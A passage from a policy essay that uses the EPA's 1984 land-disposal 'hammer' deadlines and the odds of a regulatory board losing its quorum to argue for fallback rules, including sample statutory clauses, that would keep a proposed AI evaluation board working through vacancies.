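|---|---|---|
| 8 November 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | Ban |
| 8 July 1987 | Certain liquids with cyanides, metals or strong acids, and some other toxic wastes | Ban |
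| 8 August 1988 | First third of the remaining listed wastes | Restrictions on landfills and ponds |
| 8 June 1989 | Second third | The same restrictions |
| 8 May 1990 | All remaining wastes | Ban |

The EPA could prevent a complete ban by setting treatment standards, and waste that met them could still go into a landfill. The agency could also exempt a disposal method if an applicant showed, "to a reasonable degree of certainty", that nothing hazardous would escape for as long as the waste remained dangerous. If the agency did neither, the ban took effect automatically.

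The penalty for missing the 1988 and 1989 dates, which the EPA called the "soft hammer", was milder. A company could keep using a landfill or pond that met the technical requirements for new sites, but it had to certify that it had looked for treatment and found no other practical option.

The EPA had to rank the remaining listed wastes by danger and volume and, as far as possible, deal with the worst first. For some other wastes, Congress kept the old rules in force until the agency issued new ones.

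### Did the hammers work?

The early results were encouraging. The amendments contained 76 deadlines, eight of them with hammers. By April 1988, four tasks with hammers and 62 without had come due, and the EPA had completed three of the former but only 24 of the latter, according to GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988). The fourth task with a hammer was to decide 150 requests to exempt particular wastes. The EPA decided 147 in time, and the other three applicants lost their temporary exemptions.

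Four cases are too few to prove much, and Congress may have attached hammers to the tasks that the agency would have done first anyway. The later deadlines are more informative. EPA (1990) announced the last of the five scheduled rules on 8 May 1990, the day the complete ban would have taken effect, but the agency had missed some of the deadlines that carried only a soft hammer. EPA (1989) set standards for some of the first-third wastes months late, and EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Third Third Scheduled Wastes* (1990) dealt with the rest.

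The agency did worse when missing a deadline would not trigger a ban. It missed the six-month deadlines for setting standards for newly listed wastes, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued. The EPA then agreed to a schedule and issued four sets of rules between 1991 and 1998, according to the EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*.

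In *Adding a hammer to TSCA's tool belt*, Denison (2010), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, argues that companies normally benefit from a regulator's delay because the old, looser rules continue. The penalty, or "hammer," gives them a reason to want a decision. He goes too far in claiming that the EPA meets its deadlines when there is a hammer, since it missed some under the milder penalty.

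Denison wanted a graduated version for chemicals whose safety the EPA had not reviewed in time. Production would fall by 25% in the first year after a missed deadline and by a further 25 percentage points each year after that, so it would stop in the fourth year. The chemical industry opposed even a weaker bill that only froze production. Cal Dooley, who led its trade association, said the bill would stifle innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

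The 1984 deadlines also hurt the EPA's other work. About 2,500 hazardous waste facilities may have needed cleaning up, but Congress had set no deadline for that, and the agency made little progress. The former director of its waste office told GAO that the deadlines made it harder to respond to new priorities. GAO would have preferred measurable goals, with regular reports to Congress. The Hoover Institution criticised the amendments' "extraordinarily detailed" requirements.

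A rule issued on time could also be flawed. In 1992 an appeals court found fault with part of the 1990 rule. Congress relaxed the ban for some of the affected wastes in 1996, according to the EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions Phase III* (1996). The EPA had also given companies three extra months to comply with the 1990 rule, and up to two years where treatment capacity was insufficient.

A hammer would work differently on an AI board with no members. The EPA had an administrator who could respond to industry pressure by issuing the standards. An empty board cannot respond, so developers would have to put pressure on whoever appoints its members. If opponents of deployment could veto appointments, they could keep the ban in force by leaving the board empty. Opponents of landfills had no such easy way to stop the EPA from setting standards.

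### How often a board loses its quorum by chance

O'Connell reports that Senate-confirmed posts lack a permanent holder about 20% of the time. Suppose each seat on a five-member board is empty 20% of the time, independently of the others. The board needs three members, so it loses its quorum when three or more seats are empty.

There are ten ways to choose three empty seats from five, so the probability that exactly three are empty is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12%. The probability is 0.64% for four empty seats and 0.03% for five. The probability that at least three are empty is therefore 5.8%, equivalent to about three weeks a year.

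If each seat on a five-member board is empty 40% of the time, the board lacks a quorum of three 31.7% of the time. That is more than five times as often as when each seat is empty 20% of the time. Lowering the quorum to two reduces the figure to 8.7%, because the board can still act with three seats empty, but it also means that two members can decide for the whole board.

These figures assume that one vacancy does not make another more likely. That is reasonable if members leave for personal reasons at different times, but a political dispute often affects every seat at once. Suppose a dispute leaves all five seats empty 20% of the time, and they are full otherwise. Each seat is empty as often as before, but the board lacks a quorum 20% of the time instead of 5.8%, and lowering the quorum to two does not help. The WTO's tribunal is an extreme case, because a single government has refused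 every appointment.

Staggered terms give a board some protection against blocked appointments. If five members serve five-year terms, with one ending each year, and nobody is replaced, the board loses a quorum of three after two to three years. Lowering the quorum to two adds another year, and so does letting members stay on for a year after their terms end. None of these measures helps if a president can dismiss enough members at once to break the quorum.

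### State duties that need no new regulator

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and many of the duties in them are self-executing. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). California did not have to set up an AI regulator first, because the reports go to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general can sue companies that break the law.

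Some parts still depend on the emergency office, which has to provide a way to report incidents. A developer may follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's only if the office has designated that rule. Even if the office did nothing, developers would still have to publish their frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and requires developers to register. A developer can publish a protocol without the office, but it cannot complete its registration if there is no one to accept it. Lawmakers could solve this by treating a developer as registered once it has sent the required information.

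A duty to undergo an outside audit depends on more people. Gadinis writes that California registered auditors in September 2026, but he asks what standard they are supposed to check companies against. A law that requires a registered auditor should also state whether a company may release its model while none is available. Otherwise the lack of an auditor could have the same effect as the lack of a regulator.

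Congress could also override state duties. In June 2026 two members of the House published a draft bill that would have written the federal AI testing center into law and barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. AI Central's *Passing The Buck* (2026) reports that they never formally introduced it. The draft had its own transparency rules for advanced models, but a similar law with weaker duties could remove state rules that work without a regulator and put in their place a federal body that may lack a director.

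### Sample clauses for an AI evaluation board

The following clauses are an illustration and do not come from any law or bill. They assume a five-member board with a quorum of three and a permanent staff under an evaluation director. Advanced AI models need the board's approval before release.

1. A member whose term ends stays until a successor takes office, for up to one year.
2. While it has a quorum, the board must adopt and publish a delegation. Without a quorum, the delegation lets the director test models, publish the results and attach provisional conditions to a release.
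3. Existing approvals and conditions stay in force without a quorum. A developer may release a new model on the conditions of its last board-approved model, 30 days after submitting it for testing. If the director finds a materially more dangerous capability, the model must wait for the board.
4. Without a quorum, the chair may suspend a particular model for 14 days to prevent imminent and serious harm. If there is no chair, the director may do so. Whoever uses this power must report the reasons to the legislature within 48 hours, and only a court may extend the suspension.
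5. The interim powers in clauses 2 to 4 end 14 days after the quorum returns, or after 12 months if it does not. Existing conditions stay in force. After the 12 months, a developer may give a new model only to a limited group of testers until the board has a quorum.

Suppose the board loses its quorum on 1 March 2028 and a developer submits a new model on 1 April. If the tests find no greater danger, the developer may release the model on 1 May under the old conditions. If they find that the model can break into networks that its predecessor could not, the developer has to wait. If the quorum returns on 1 September, the director's interim powers end on 15 September and the board can change the conditions. If the seats are still empty on 1 March 2029, developers may release later models only to testers.

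Clause 2 does not cover a board that has never had members, since such a board cannot have delegated anything. The statute would need to name an interim holder of the board's powers until the first members are appointed, as Congress did for the consumer finance bureau, and set standard conditions for developers with no approved model.

### Objections from developers and their critics

A developer could object that an unelected official can hold back its product for up to a year. The delay would be expensive, since leading models have recently kept their lead for a median of only about seven weeks. The law could let the developer challenge the director's finding in court immediately. This would prevent a repeat of what happened in 2017, when some opponents of energy companies could neither get a decision from the commission nor sue.

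Thirty days is also short for a thorough evaluation. Gadinis reports that METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four laboratories for a month in spring 2026. A month therefore seems long enough for useful testing, but it may not be enough to find every danger.

Critics of the industry could object that old conditions may not suit a new model. A series of small improvements could also add up to a large one while the board is absent. Clause 3 limits this risk by comparing each model with the last one the board approved, not the last one the developer released. But the comparison still depends on the director's tests, and the director may come under pressure to find no large improvement. Publishing the results would at least let outsiders check them.

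The time limits can be criticised as too loose or too strict. Mendelson (2020) accepts that presidents need unconfirmed officials for short periods, but argues that the Vacancies Act lets them serve too long. Agencies also get around its limits by delegation. In September 2020, according to the Cato Institute, officials were "performing the duties" of 21 posts whose time limits had expired. Clause 5 prevents this by ending the delegated powers too. But O'Connell warns that an agency may be unable to do its work if the law restricts both acting officials and delegations.

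The 12-month limit also gives opponents of deployment a reason to block appointments, because if they succeed for a year, new models will reach only a few testers. Without the limit, the director could run the system indefinitely and nobody would have much reason to fill the board. A longer period, or a less restrictive rule afterwards, would give opponents less reason to block appointments but give developers' allies more.

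### The case for private standards

None of these clauses would stop a president from dismissing the board's members. An AI board that could block releases would clearly use executive power, so after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes from the decision that any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House. He overstates the decision by exempting only the Federal Reserve, because the Supreme Court also left open whether some other protections are valid.

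Gadinis wants an independent private body to write safety standards and outside auditors to check that AI companies follow them. His model is international accounting. The accounting profession set up a standards committee in London in 1973, but the US securities regulator refused to recognise the committee's rules until it became more independent. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over who joins the board, but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the use of those standards.

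This arrangement has an advantage during a vacancy. A president cannot dismiss the members of a private board in London, and auditors can keep applying its published standards even if it has no members. AI companies already have some of what this arrangement needs, since they publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release.

But a private board can have empty seats too, because the veto that protects its independence from industry also lets regulators block appointments. The accounting board took 28 years to become independent of the profession, and AI standards would need updating far more often than accounting rules. Companies would have little reason to obey an expensive standard unless a law or a regulator required it.

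A law could combine the two approaches by making the latest private standard apply whenever the public board has no quorum. An auditor could then check a new model without waiting for the board. But if the auditor found an immediate danger and the company refused to withdraw the model, someone would still need the legal power to stop it. Clause 4 would give that power to the chair or the director.
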